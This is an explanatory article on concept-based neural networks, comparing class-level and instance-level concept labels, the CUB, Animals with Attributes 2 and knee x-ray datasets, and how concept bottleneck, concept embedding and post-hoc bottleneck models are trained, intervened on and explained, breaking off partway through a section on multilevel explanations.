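# Labelling Cost and Explanation Quality in Concept-Based Neural Networks

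## What is a concept-based network, and what labels does it need?

A concept-based neural network is a classifier that explains its predictions using properties people have names for. Given a photograph of a bird, it outputs the species and the properties behind that choice, such as black wing, hooked beak and striped belly. Researchers call these properties concepts. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, define concepts as abstract things that a person can understand, that many examples share, and that are directly relevant to the task. "Black wing" qualifies because many species have black wings, which distinguish them from the many that don't.

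Most of these networks have to learn their concepts from labels that someone supplies. Describing each of 200 species once is far less work than describing nearly 12,000 photographs of them. It is hard to know how much worse the explanations are when people describe only the species.

### Why an ordinary classifier does not explain itself

An ordinary image classifier passes the colour values of an image's pixels through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer computes a new set of numbers, called features, from the layer before, and the last layer turns these features into one score per class. Training adjusts the arithmetic until the right class tends to get the highest score, but it does not tie any particular feature to a property a person would recognise.

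Researchers have looked for such properties anyway. In an image network, the natural place to look is the filter, a small pattern detector that the network applies across the whole picture. One method compares the region where a filter responds strongly with the region people have outlined as, for example, "head", and assigns the filter that concept if the two regions overlap enough. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) reviews this work and describes some filters that fit a combination of concepts better than any single one ("water or river, but not blue"), and some concepts that show up more clearly in a weighted mix of filters than in any one filter. A person who reads out the features behind a prediction therefore gets a long row of numbers, few of which correspond to a word. A saliency map, which marks the regions of the image that contributed most to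 an output, is easier to read, but it doesn't show whether the region's colour, its shape or something else mattered.

### Explaining afterwards, or building the concepts in

One way to explain a network in words is to search its features for concepts after training, without changing the network. To find "stripes", a researcher collects images with and without stripes, runs them through the network, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets of features. The direction that points from "without" to "with" is the concept activation vector for stripes. Moving the features of a zebra photograph along that direction shows whether the zebra score goes up. This method needs only a modest set of example images for each concept. However, a classifier fitted to another network's features (a probe) may pick up a mere correlation. Lee and colleagues warn that the features may allow someone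 to predict stripes even if the network does not use stripes to classify an image as a zebra.

The alternative is to build a network that has to use the concepts to make its prediction. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave this design its current form and name. One part of the network, *g*, turns the image *x* into a list of concept scores, *ĉ* = *g*(*x*), with one score per concept. Another part, *f*, computes the prediction from these scores alone, *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*). Anyone can therefore overwrite the score for "bone spur", recompute *f*, and see whether the diagnosis changes. Koh and colleagues point out that with a probe, even one that predicts a concept accurately, it is unclear how to alter the network's features so that only that concept changes.

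*Concept Bottleneck Models* also reports that bottleneck models recover concepts more accurately than probes on an ordinary network. On bird photographs, the probes got 9% of the concept labels wrong and the bottleneck models 3%. On knee x-rays, where the concepts are grades, the best probe had an error of 0.68 and the bottleneck models about 0.53, compared with about 1 for always guessing the average. Self-explaining neural networks, which form their own concepts from the class labels alone and leave people to work out what each one means, did no better than the ordinary network when probed for the knee concepts. If practitioners already know which concepts matter, then, it helps to train on them, which requires concept labels.

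### Class-level and instance-level labels

The pigeon guillemot is a seabird with red legs. Under class-level labelling, every photograph of the species gets the label "red legs" because a species table lists that trait, even if the photograph shows a bird floating with its legs underwater. Under instance-level labelling, a person examines each photograph individually and would not be able to see the legs in this one.

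A training example consists of an image *x*, a list of concept labels *c* and a class *y*. With class-level labels, *c* depends only on *y*, so it is row *y* of an attribute-class table with one row per class and one column per concept. With instance-level labels, two images of the same class can have different lists.

Class-level and instance-level labels can use the same words but mean different things. As a class-level label, "red legs" means roughly that birds of this species have red legs, while as an instance-level label it means that red legs are visible in this picture. *Attribute learning in large-scale datasets* (Russakovsky and Fei-Fei, 2010) illustrates the difference with "all frogs are green" and "this particular frog is green".

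A class-level label can fail to describe a particular picture because the part it refers to is out of sight. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, show a case in which the species label gives a leg colour that the photograph's annotator could not see. The label can also fail because members of a class differ. Males and females of one species may have different plumage, and if the table records only what most photographs show, it marks the rarer trait as absent even for birds that visibly have it.

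Instance-level labels have different faults, most of which come from the annotators. Saralajew and colleagues found a photograph of a bird's head for which an annotator had recorded concepts of the body and tail. Annotators also find it hard to agree on some concepts. Russakovsky and Fei-Fei had three or four people judge each of 9,600 images for 20 attributes. The labels were ambiguous for 34% of images on "smooth" and 28% on "rough", but for no more than 21% on any other attribute. Unless the annotator also records whether a bird's legs were visible, a "no" for a particular leg colour could mean either that the legs are another colour or that they are hidden.

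Because class-level labels fix the whole list of concepts for each species, a network that has recognised the species can get every concept label right without any evidence from the legs or the beak. Saralajew and colleagues make this point about the bird data. Koh and colleagues measured the 3% error above against class-level labels, so it may partly reflect how well the network tells species apart.

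A class-level label can be true of a bird even when the picture doesn't show the feature. A birdwatcher who identifies a floating guillemot by its wings can correctly say that it has red legs, though she can't see them. The label becomes misleading when a network gives "red legs" as a reason for its identification and the reader assumes the legs are visible in the picture.

### Where the idea comes from

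Both kinds of label were already in use in 2009, when two computer vision papers used nameable properties for recognition. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, wanted to recognise animals for which the system had no training pictures. They used a table describing 50 animals by 85 attributes. The system learns to detect the attributes from pictures of some of the animals, and can then recognise a new animal from its description alone. For each attribute, it estimates the probability that the image fits the new animal's description and divides this by how common that attribute value was in training. It then multiplies the results together and chooses the animal with the largest product. Russakovsky and Fei-Fei later tried the same calculation on five classes the system had not been trained on, using much less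 detailed descriptions ("white, furry" for a spitz). It classified about half the images correctly, compared with the fifth expected from guessing.

The other paper, *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (Kumar, Berg and colleagues, 2009), tested methods for deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Kumar and colleagues trained detectors for 65 describable traits, such as a moustache or a round face, on images that crowdworkers had labelled one by one, and then compared the two photographs' scores. This cut the error rate of the best earlier method by 24% on a standard test. They also trained detectors for resemblance to the eyes, nose or mouth of particular reference people, which needed no trait labels and covered likenesses that are hard to put into words. These cut the error by 26% alone and by 32% when combined with the trait detectors. The gain from combining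 them suggests that a list of named properties leaves out some of what identifies a thing, a limitation that has stayed with the field.

Networks trained directly from pixels to answers soon became more accurate than early concept-based systems, and the idea survived mainly where training images were scarce. It returned in 2020, when Koh and colleagues showed that a modern network with a concept bottleneck could come close to the accuracy of an ordinary one, and match it on the knee x-rays. Among the papers they surveyed in *What's in the Bottle* (2026), Knab, Steinmann and colleagues counted two on such models from 2020 and fifty from 2025. More than 80% of the surveyed papers deal only with images, so what researchers know about concept labels is mostly about labelling images.

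### The three main datasets

Caltech-UCSD Birds, or CUB, is the standard dataset for testing concept-based networks. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes its 11,788 photographs of 200 species, gathered from Flickr, and its 312 yes-or-no attributes, taken from an online tool for identifying birds. The attributes fall into 28 groups; belly colour alone has 15 options. Crowdworkers labelled the attributes in each photograph. Others marked where 15 body parts were and whether each was visible, which matters because many of the birds sit partly behind branches. Researchers later used these locations to check whether a network finds a wing concept on the wing.

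Each attribute label came from a single worker with no particular knowledge of birds, and workers differed over whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues dealt with the noise by majority vote. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", they gave that label to all crows. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112. Most later work uses this version. CUB's usual class-level labels are therefore aggregated from instance-level labels, so using them saved no labelling work. Copying a table from a field guide would have taken much less work, though the labels might have differed in places. Caltech (2011) also warns on the dataset's page that the test photographs may overlap with ImageNet, the large photo collection on which researchers commonly pretrain their networks, so species accuracies on CUB may be somewhat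 inflated.

The labels in Animals with Attributes 2 were class-level from the start. The Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA, 2017) released the dataset to replace the 2009 collection, with 37,322 freely licensed images of the same 50 animals. Each animal has 85 numerical attribute values, which can express degrees. The table of values goes back to a 1991 cognitive science study by Osherson and colleagues, while the photographs date from 2016, so the values describe the animals in general rather than these photographs.

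The third dataset comes from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which followed people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations from 4,172 of these people, where each observation is one knee at one visit. The task is to predict a severity grade. Radiologists assessed 18 other clinical features of each knee, and Koh and colleagues dropped eight that were almost always absent. The remaining ten describe bone spurs, hardening of the bone and narrowing of the joint space at different places in the knee. Doctors use these features to determine the grade, so the concepts suit the task unusually well.

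These are instance-level labels, since two knees with the same grade can differ in their bone spurs. They are among the best such labels in the field, but some were inferred from a diagnosis rather than read from an x-ray. Two radiologists graded the joint space for every participant. A single radiologist read the other features, and only for participants who had reached a set severity in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, the researchers filled in zeros for these features, on the sensible assumption that a person without osteoarthritis would not show its signs.

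### What makes an explanation good

People may mean any of three things when they call a concept explanation good, and a network can do well on one and badly on another.

People who call an explanation good may mean that the concept it names is really in the image. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a rhinoceros. If the horn is the most important concept behind the prediction, the picture should show a horn, and a map of where the network found that concept should highlight the area around it. Testing this requires labels that record what each image contains. If the labels come from a species table instead, "red legs" counts as correct for the floating guillemot, even though the photograph doesn't show its legs.

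They may mean that the prediction depends on the concept. A network could correctly report a horn but predict "rhinoceros" because of the grey skin. Saralajew and colleagues distinguish two ways this dependence can fail. First, the class prediction may use information that the named concepts do not express. Leakage occurs when the concept scores carry information about the class that is not part of what the concepts mean. Second, the prediction may use the scores as designed while the scores respond to the wrong thing, as when the score for "curved beak" follows the general look of the species. That score lacks grounding, meaning that it does not respond to the visual evidence a person would use for the concept. This matters in practice because a user who inspects the beak and corrects the score gives the network a number that never represented the beak during training.

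Or they may mean that the explanation helps somebody, as when a radiologist catches an error she would have missed or a user learns when to distrust the network. Presence and dependence do not guarantee this. A list of 112 accurate scores may be more than anyone will read, so Knab and colleagues ask for concept sets small enough to inspect. Only studies with people can show whether an explanation helps, and the founding experiments included none. Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by taking corrected values from the dataset's labels, and wrote that showing a real benefit from a radiologist and a model working together would need more careful human studies. Five years later, Sinha and Zhang still listed the effectiveness of human corrections as an open question.

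## How are concept bottleneck models built, and what do they explain?

A concept bottleneck model computes its prediction as *ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* maps the input to concept scores and *f* maps those scores to a class. Koh and colleagues make such a model from an ordinary classifier by resizing one of its layers to *k* units, one per concept, and adding a term to the training objective that penalises the difference between each unit's output and its concept's label. The layers up to the resized one then form *g*, and the layers after it form *f*. The model needs concept labels only during training, because it predicts the concepts itself when given a new photograph.

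For the birds, *g* was Inception-v3, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, and *f* was a single linear layer from 112 concept scores to 200 species. For the knee x-rays, *g* was ResNet-18, a smaller image network, and *f* was a three-layer network. A linear layer's explanations are easy to read because it has exactly one weight for each pair of concept and class, which a three-layer network lacks.

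### Three ways to train the two parts

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the label. Here *L*ⱼ is the loss on concept *j*, and *T* is the loss on the class. Training example *i* consists of an image *x*ᵢ, concept labels *c*ᵢⱼ and a class *y*ᵢ. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training with these losses.

In independent training, the two parts learn separately, and *f* learns from the concept labels themselves:

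- *g* minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ *L*ⱼ(*g*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ), *c*ᵢⱼ)
- *f* minimises Σᵢ *T*(*f*(*c*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

The weakness of this scheme is that *f* trains on correct labels but receives *g*'s predictions when the model is used. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) states that independent training keeps the scores closest to what people mean by the concepts, but tends to perform worse because of this mismatch. The mismatch is especially large with class-level labels, because *f* trains on at most 200 different inputs, one for each row of the attribute-class table, and never on a partly wrong or uncertain one.

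Sequential training removes the mismatch. It trains *g* in the same way, freezes it, and then trains *f* on the predicted scores:

- *f* minimises Σᵢ *T*(*f*(*g*(*x*ᵢ)), *y*ᵢ), with *g* fixed

If *g* often confuses grey wings with brown ones, *f* can learn to rely less on wing colour. The class labels still don't influence *g*, so the concept scores cannot drift towards whatever helps identify the species.

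Joint training allows that drift, within limits. It trains both parts at once on a weighted sum:

- *f* and *g* together minimise Σᵢ [ *T*(*f*(*g*(*x*ᵢ)), *y*ᵢ) + λ Σⱼ *L*ⱼ(*g*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ), *c*ᵢⱼ) ]

The weight λ sets how heavily concept errors count relative to class errors. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary classifier with an unusually narrow layer. As λ grows very large, concept accuracy takes priority and the result approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best task accuracy among those that preserved high concept accuracy, which was 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds. Even at 0.01, the concept losses together weigh about as much as the class loss, because the formula adds up the losses of 112 concepts.

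Joint training remains common. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses the same weighted sum for a newer design. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares all three schemes on MVTec AD, an industrial inspection dataset, and chooses joint training because it performed about as well as independent training and was slightly better at telling faulty items from sound ones. The choice of scheme seems to matter less on MVTec AD than it did on the bird data.

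### What the bottleneck cost in accuracy

Koh and colleagues measured the following errors on test images, with a standard network of the same shape, trained without concept labels, for comparison.

| Training scheme | Bird species error | Bird concept error | X-ray grade error | X-ray concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
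| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Standard network | 17.5% | – | 0.441 | – |

The x-ray figures are root mean squared errors, a kind of average error that gives large errors extra weight. A typical error is a little under half a grade on a scale from 0 to 3. The original medical scale has five levels, but Koh and colleagues merged the lowest two. Most x-rays at those two levels had zeros filled in for their concepts, so the concepts could not have been used to distinguish one level from the other.

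The bottleneck did not worsen performance on the x-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by two to seven percentage points, and joint training recovered most of that loss. Joint training also gave the lowest concept error on the birds, though not on the x-rays. One likely reason is that the bird labels were assigned to each species by majority vote, so recognising the species is enough to get them right, whereas each x-ray was labelled individually. The two experiments also differ in subject, network and number of concepts, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the labels.

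A concept error of 3% is also less impressive than it sounds, because a bird has only a minority of the 112 properties and a model that always answered "absent" would usually be right. Koh and colleagues therefore gave the rarer "present" labels extra weight in training. They also reported the F1 score, a stricter measure that ignores correctly predicted absences and is 1 for a perfect model. The bottleneck models still did better on it, averaging 0.92 compared with 0.77 for the probes on a standard network.

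They also trained a network to predict species and concepts side by side, without forcing the species prediction to go through the concepts. It got the species wrong 16.2% of the time, less often than the standard network. The bottleneck model therefore lost accuracy because it discarded image information that the 112 scores did not carry, not because it learned the concepts. The side-by-side network can't replace a bottleneck, though, because changing one of its concept scores has no effect on the species it predicts.

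#### When concepts help

Concept labels can also make up for a shortage of images. On the x-rays, a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data matched a standard network trained on all of it. On the bird images, concept labels did not reduce the data needed by a comparable amount, and the joint model was only slightly more accurate than the standard network when images were scarce.

Koh and colleagues offer a piece of theory for when to expect such a gain. Suppose that an input consists of *d* numbers, that *k* concepts are noisy weighted sums of those numbers, and that the target is a noisy weighted sum of the concepts. Call the variance of the noise in the concepts σ²_C and in the target σ²_Y. Some error is unavoidable because of the noise, and the excess error is whatever a fitted model adds to it. With many training examples, the excess error of an independently trained bottleneck,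 divided by that of a model fitted straight from input to target, is at most

((*k*/*d*)·σ²_Y + σ²_C) / (σ²_Y + σ²_C).

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input numbers, a target variance of 1 and a concept variance of 0.1, the formula gives (0.01 + 0.1)/1.1, or one tenth. The bottleneck helps when there are few concepts and their labels are less noisy than the target's. Real image networks are not weighted sums, so the formula is only a rough guide to how they behave. It does suggest that noisy concept labels can cancel the benefit of having them.

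Concepts can also protect a model from misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues cut the CUB birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. Each species always appeared in one kind of scene during training, and they shuffled the pairings for the test. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the bottleneck models between 48% and 50%. A concept such as "black wing" occurs in many species and so against many backgrounds, which makes the background a poor clue to it. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and don't expect every set of concepts to give the same protection.

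#### Where accuracy stands now

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, trained several kinds of bottleneck on CUB with the same image network, ResNet-50. The standard design identified 70% of the birds correctly, with a concept accuracy of 95%, and a network without a bottleneck identified 73%. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, report that their standard model identified 67.4% of the birds, with a concept accuracy of 94.9%. Koh and colleagues identified 80% of the birds with joint training in 2020, but image networks and training recipes differ from paper to paper, so results can only be usefully compared within one paper, where the gaps on CUB are small.

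Alshami and colleagues also used PartImageNet, which has 158 classes and 40 concepts, all of them parts of objects. Many classes share the same parts, so even a classifier that received the correct yes-or-no label for every part identified only about 12% of the images. Improving *g* could not have raised that figure. Yet the standard bottleneck model reached 71% on the same data. Its *f* receives graded scores (what Hoffmann and colleagues call soft concepts) instead of a plain yes or no (hard concepts), which can allow leakage. Bottlenecks with hard concepts reached only 9% or 10%. High task accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the named concepts were enough to classify the images.

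### Reading an explanation off the last layer

When *f* is a single linear layer, the score of a class is a weighted sum of the concept scores plus a constant:

score of class *y* = *b*ᵧ + *w*₁ᵧ*ĉ*₁ + *w*₂ᵧ*ĉ*₂ + … + *w*ₖᵧ*ĉ*ₖ

The class with the highest total wins. Each concept adds one term to the sum, and that term, the weight times the concept score, is the concept's contribution. Take an invented example with three concepts and the class "pigeon guillemot":

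| Concept | Concept score | Weight for this class | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black eye | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Red legs | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.20 |
| Striped belly | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.20 |

Without the constant, the class score is 1.45. "Black eye" has the highest concept score, but "red legs" contributes more than twice as much to the class score. Ranking concepts by their concept scores would therefore mislead readers about why the model chose this species. Aysel and colleagues warn against this mistake because the weights can greatly raise or lower a concept's effect on the class.

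A concept's importance can be global or local. Global importance is the concept's weight for a class, which is the same for every image and measures how much the model generally relies on the concept to predict that class. Local importance is the concept's contribution, which depends on the image. For example, "red legs" has a large global importance for the guillemot, but its local importance is close to zero in a photograph where its score is close to zero.

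Global importance is useful for checking a model before anyone uses it. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, list the largest weights of a model that classifies skin lesions. Blue-whitish veils and irregular streaks count towards "malignant", and regular streaks towards "benign", which agrees with what dermatologists look for. If the model had given a large weight to something medically irrelevant, a doctor could have spotted it without reviewing individual cases. Yuksekgonul and colleagues add that the weights may not reflect a concept's causal effect, partly because concepts interact.

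The model chooses the class with the highest total, so a concept's contribution affects the choice only if its weights differ between classes. If "black eye" had a score of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5 for all 200 species, it would add 0.45 to every total and leave the choice unchanged. To explain why the model chose a guillemot over a cormorant, one has to multiply each concept's score by the difference between its weights for the two species.

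The explanation also depends on whether the concept scores are probabilities or logits. The example uses probabilities between 0 and 1, so a concept that is clearly absent contributes almost nothing. The sequential and joint bird models of Koh and colleagues instead pass on logits, the raw numbers that a network converts into probabilities. A probability of *p* corresponds to a logit of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. In the example, the logits would be about 2.2, 0.4 and −1.4. With the same weights, the contributions would become 1.1, 0.8 and 1.4, and "striped belly" would move from last place to first, because its absence would now count as evidence for the guillemot. A real model trained on logits would learn different weights, but the explanation would still need to be worded as "no striped belly". Koh and colleagues also tried a joint bird model that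 passed on probabilities, but it was less accurate, with a species error of 22.4% instead of 19.9%.

This arithmetic does not work for the x-ray model, because its *f* has three layers. The natural way to explain a prediction of severe arthritis there is to lower the score for "joint space narrowing", recompute the grade, and check whether the model still predicts severe arthritis.

### Interventions

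An intervention replaces a predicted concept score with a corrected value and recomputes the class prediction. If a birdwatcher looks at the photograph in the example and sees that the legs are red, she can change the score for "red legs" from 0.6 to 1. This raises the concept's contribution from 1.2 to 2.0 and the guillemot's total from 1.45 to 2.25. If she sees black legs and enters 0, the total falls to 0.25 and the model will probably predict another species. She can make either correction without knowing anything about guillemots. Koh and colleagues expected interventions to be most useful when people can recognise the concepts more easily than the class, as in this example.

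Correcting a concept score changes a number inside the model, and we can't infer anything from this about cause and effect in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of a swollen knee. Suppose swelling accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it. Correcting the model's score for swelling can still improve its diagnosis, even though reducing the swelling itself would not change whether the patient has arthritis.

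The definition of an intervention leaves some practical choices open. If a model uses logits, there is no obvious value for "present", since logits have no upper limit. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the concept's logits in the training data for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They also corrected related bird concepts as a group, since reporting that a wing is black also rules out red, grey and brown.

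Hoffmann and colleagues separate the policy, which selects the concepts to correct, from the strategy, which sets their new values. One sensible policy is to start with the concept whose probability is closest to one half. Their model also estimates how concepts vary together, so when a user corrects one score, it adjusts the others to their most likely values given the correction. They add this part to a trained bottleneck model without retraining the rest. This took about 12 minutes on CUB, compared with two hours for training the bottleneck model itself.

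An intervention corrects a single prediction, whereas editing the model's weights can correct a systematic error because it affects every prediction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this with training sets in which a misleading concept accompanied a class. In one, every photograph of a table also showed a dog, while the test photographs did not. Over ten such cases, the models averaged 65.6% accuracy. Setting the weight from the misleading concept ("dog") to the class ("table") to zero raised this to 68.6%, and scaling up the remaining weights to compensate raised it to 75.0%. Further training on images like those in the test reached 85.9%. Editing the weights therefore achieved almost half the accuracy gain of further training and required no new images, although the researchers had to know which concept was causing the errors.

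### Concept embedding models

A single number per concept is a narrow channel, and the accuracy lost on the birds shows the cost. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, widen it by giving each concept a vector, a list of *m* numbers. From the features of an image, their model computes two vectors for each concept *j*, one for the case that the concept is present, *v*ⱼ⁺, and one for the case that it is absent, *v*ⱼ⁻. A small scoring function, which all concepts share, looks at both vectors and outputs the probability *p*ⱼ that the concept is present. The model then mixes the two:

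*v*ⱼ = *p*ⱼ*v*ⱼ⁺ + (1 − *p*ⱼ)*v*ⱼ⁻

Finally, it joins the mixed vectors of all concepts end to end and passes them to *f*, again a linear layer. With 112 concepts and 16 numbers per vector, *f* receives 1,792 numbers instead of 112. Training is joint, with one loss for the class and one for the probabilities.

A user intervenes by changing a concept's probability. If the model gave "white wings" a probability of 0.1 and the wings are in fact white, the user sets it to 1, and *f* receives the "present" vector instead of a mixture that was nine tenths "absent". Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prepare the model for this by replacing each probability with the correct label in a random quarter of cases during training.

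The extra capacity helps most when the concepts leave out much of what determines the class. On photographs of celebrities, with only six concepts for 256 classes, the concept embedding model was 5% more accurate than a network trained without concepts. On CUB, which has many concepts, Alshami and colleagues found that the model reached 73% accuracy, three points above the standard bottleneck and level with the network trained without concepts.

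However, the explanation becomes harder to interpret. The user sees the list of probabilities, but *f* works with the vectors. The contribution of "white wings" to a class is a sum of 16 products, and it can differ between two birds that both have a probability of 1. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted the vectors for "white wings", birds with and without white wings formed two separate groups, as intended. Within each group, birds of the same species lay close together. The researchers take this as a sign that the vectors capture meaning beyond the label. It also means that the "white wings" vector contains information about the species that is unrelated to whether the wings are white.

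### Post-hoc concept bottleneck models

All the models described so far need concept labels for their whole training set, from either a table or annotators. Yuksekgonul and colleagues designed the post-hoc concept bottleneck model to avoid this. They freeze a trained network and build the bottleneck on its features in three steps.

The first step finds a concept activation vector for each concept from example images with and without it. A linear support vector machine separates the two groups of images with the flat boundary that has the widest margin. The vector *v*ⱼ perpendicular to that boundary is the concept's direction.

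The second step computes the concept scores of a new image by projecting its features *e* onto each direction:

*ĉ*ⱼ = (*e* · *v*ⱼ) / ‖*v*ⱼ‖²

The result is how far the features extend in the direction of *v*ⱼ, measured in multiples of *v*ⱼ's length. For example, if the features were (3, 1) and *v*ⱼ were (2, 0), the score would be 6/4 = 1.5. Unlike the probabilities above, this score has no fixed meaning. The formula uses the direction of the boundary but not its position, so a score above zero doesn't by itself mean that the concept is present.

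The third step trains a linear layer to predict the classes from these scores, using only class labels. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes many of them to zero, so each class depends on fewer concepts and its explanation stays short. Users can read off weights and contributions as before.

The example images may come from a different dataset than the one the network is meant to classify, and a vision-language model can supply a direction from the concept's name alone. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 50 images with each concept and 50 without. Aysel and colleagues needed more when they rebuilt the model for CUB. They reached 59.1% task accuracy with 100 of each, close to the original 58.8%, but only 34.1% with 50 of each.

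The two papers differ widely on how much this bottleneck reduces accuracy. Both started with a CUB-trained ResNet-18 from the same public collection. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that it identified 61.2% of the birds without a bottleneck, while Aysel and colleagues report 75.4%. The bottleneck lowers accuracy by about two percentage points relative to the first figure and about sixteen relative to the second. The claim that post-hoc models lose almost no accuracy on CUB depends on using the lower baseline figure.

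On other data, the loss in performance depended on how well the concepts suited the task. With eight medical concepts for skin lesions, the model's score for ranking malignant above benign lesions, where 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.963 to 0.947. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with 170 general-purpose concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore offer a hybrid that adds a second linear layer directly from the features to the classes, trained to supply what the concepts miss. It raised CIFAR-100 accuracy to 68.0%. But part of each prediction then bypasses the concepts, so the listed contributions no longer add up to the class score. Editing the weights also worked less well on the hybrid, because information about the misleading concept could still reach the prediction through the second layer.

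A post-hoc model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its concepts mean anything. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concept directions with random ones and found that, on CIFAR-100, the models with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random directions. Each score is one measurement of the features, so if the features vary in only *m* independent ways, *m* random measurements are generally enough to recover them, whatever the scores are named. The last layer can then classify the image as the original network would have done.

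Schmalwasser and colleagues also tested what happens when the example images look unlike the images the model has to classify. They used artificial pictures of objects, such as a red striped square, for which they knew every concept exactly, but learned the concept directions from abstract patterns. The concept scores were 98% accurate on the patterns but only 77% on the objects. The model's last layer still classified every object correctly, because it had learned to use whatever information the scores contained. When they replaced that layer with the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes, accuracy fell to 21%.

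## How can a network explain images in words and highlighted regions using only class descriptions?

A concept bottleneck model can show that "striped belly" counted towards its prediction, but not which part of the photograph raised that concept's score. A saliency map marks a region without identifying what about it mattered. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2024), in *Multilevel explainable artificial intelligence*, combine the two, on the grounds that people explain what they see by both naming a feature and pointing to it. Their network lists the concepts behind a prediction and produces a separate saliency map for each one. It learns from an attribute-class table and ordinary class labels, so nobody has to label concepts or outline regions in individual photographs. Aysel's doctoral thesis, *Multilevel Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the fullest account of the method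 and its experiments.

### The three parts

The method chains together three networks, which we can call the feature extractor, the concept network and the table network.

The feature extractor is a pretrained image network without its final layers. Aysel used ResNet101 for the animal images in Animals with Attributes 2 and VGG16 for the bird images in CUB. The extractor divides each image into an 8 by 8 grid and computes 2,048 features per cell for the animal images and 512 for the bird images.

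The concept network is a single convolutional layer, which applies the same calculation all over the grid. For each concept *k* it outputs a channel *M*ₖ, a grid of 64 numbers that indicate how strongly each cell matches the concept. There are 85 channels for the animals and 312 for the birds, one for each column of the attribute-class table. The concept score is the channel's average:

*ĉ*ₖ = (1/64) Σᵢⱼ *M*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

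The table network has three layers and turns the list of concept scores into a class. It learns to do this from the attribute-class table alone and never receives an image.

In the notation used for bottleneck models, the first two networks make up *g* and the table network is *f*. Aysel therefore describes the method as a variant of the concept bottleneck model that has the advantage of needing concept labels only for classes, while bottleneck models typically need them for every image. Koh and colleagues also trained their bird models on class-level labels, so for the bird images this advantage is smaller and the saliency maps are the clearer difference.

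### Training

Training starts with the table, whose values for the animals run from 0 to 100. The dalmatian, for example, has 100 for "spots" and 0 for "gray". Aysel standardises the values so that typical entries are near zero and high ones are positive.

Fifty rows, one per animal, are too few to train the table network well. It would learn to recognise each animal's exact description, but the scores from photographs are always somewhat wrong. Aysel makes 100 copies of each row and changes eight randomly chosen entries in every copy. A positive entry becomes −0.5, and any other entry becomes 1.5. For example, one copy of the zebra's row may mark stripes as absent, and the table network must still classify it as a zebra. This produces 5,000 training rows for the animals and 20,000 for the birds.

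Accuracy depends a good deal on the number of copies. When Aysel changed 32 of the 85 entries in each copy, a table network trained on 100 copies per animal still classified over 90% of unseen rows correctly, compared with 65% for ten copies per animal. This tolerance for wrong entries is useful, but it also means a prediction rarely depends on any one concept, since the table network has learned to classify animals correctly when several concepts are wrong.

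Once the table network is trained, Aysel freezes it and trains the concept network on photographs. The thesis describes the training signal for this step in two ways that don't quite agree. One is an equation in which the concept network minimises

Σᵢ ℓ(*a*(*y*ᵢ), *ĉ*(*x*ᵢ)),

where *a*(*y*ᵢ) is the table row for the class of image *i* and ℓ measures the distance between that row and the predicted scores. Under this description, every concept has a target of its own, and a zebra photograph with a low "stripes" score counts as an error.

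The other description says that the concept network learns from pairs of images and class labels, together with the frozen table network. The natural way to do this is to minimise

Σᵢ *T*(*f*(*ĉ*(*x*ᵢ)), *y*ᵢ),

where *T* is the loss on the class, and to adjust only the concept network. Now no concept has its own target. A zebra photograph may get a low "stripes" score without penalty, so long as the table network still answers "zebra". The result is close to joint training with no weight on the concept losses, except that the table has fixed the last part of the network in advance.

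Under either description, each training photograph has only a class label, and any meaning the concepts have comes from the table. Aysel calls the concept learning unsupervised because no photograph has concept labels, although the table supervises it indirectly. According to the thesis, the table network stays frozen while the concept network trains. This detail would be irrelevant if the concept network only had to match table rows, so it suggests that the experiments used the version of the loss with class labels.

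### From scores to words and maps

To choose which concepts to name, Aysel computes a gradient for each one:

*u*ₖ = ∂(score of the predicted class) / ∂*ĉ*ₖ

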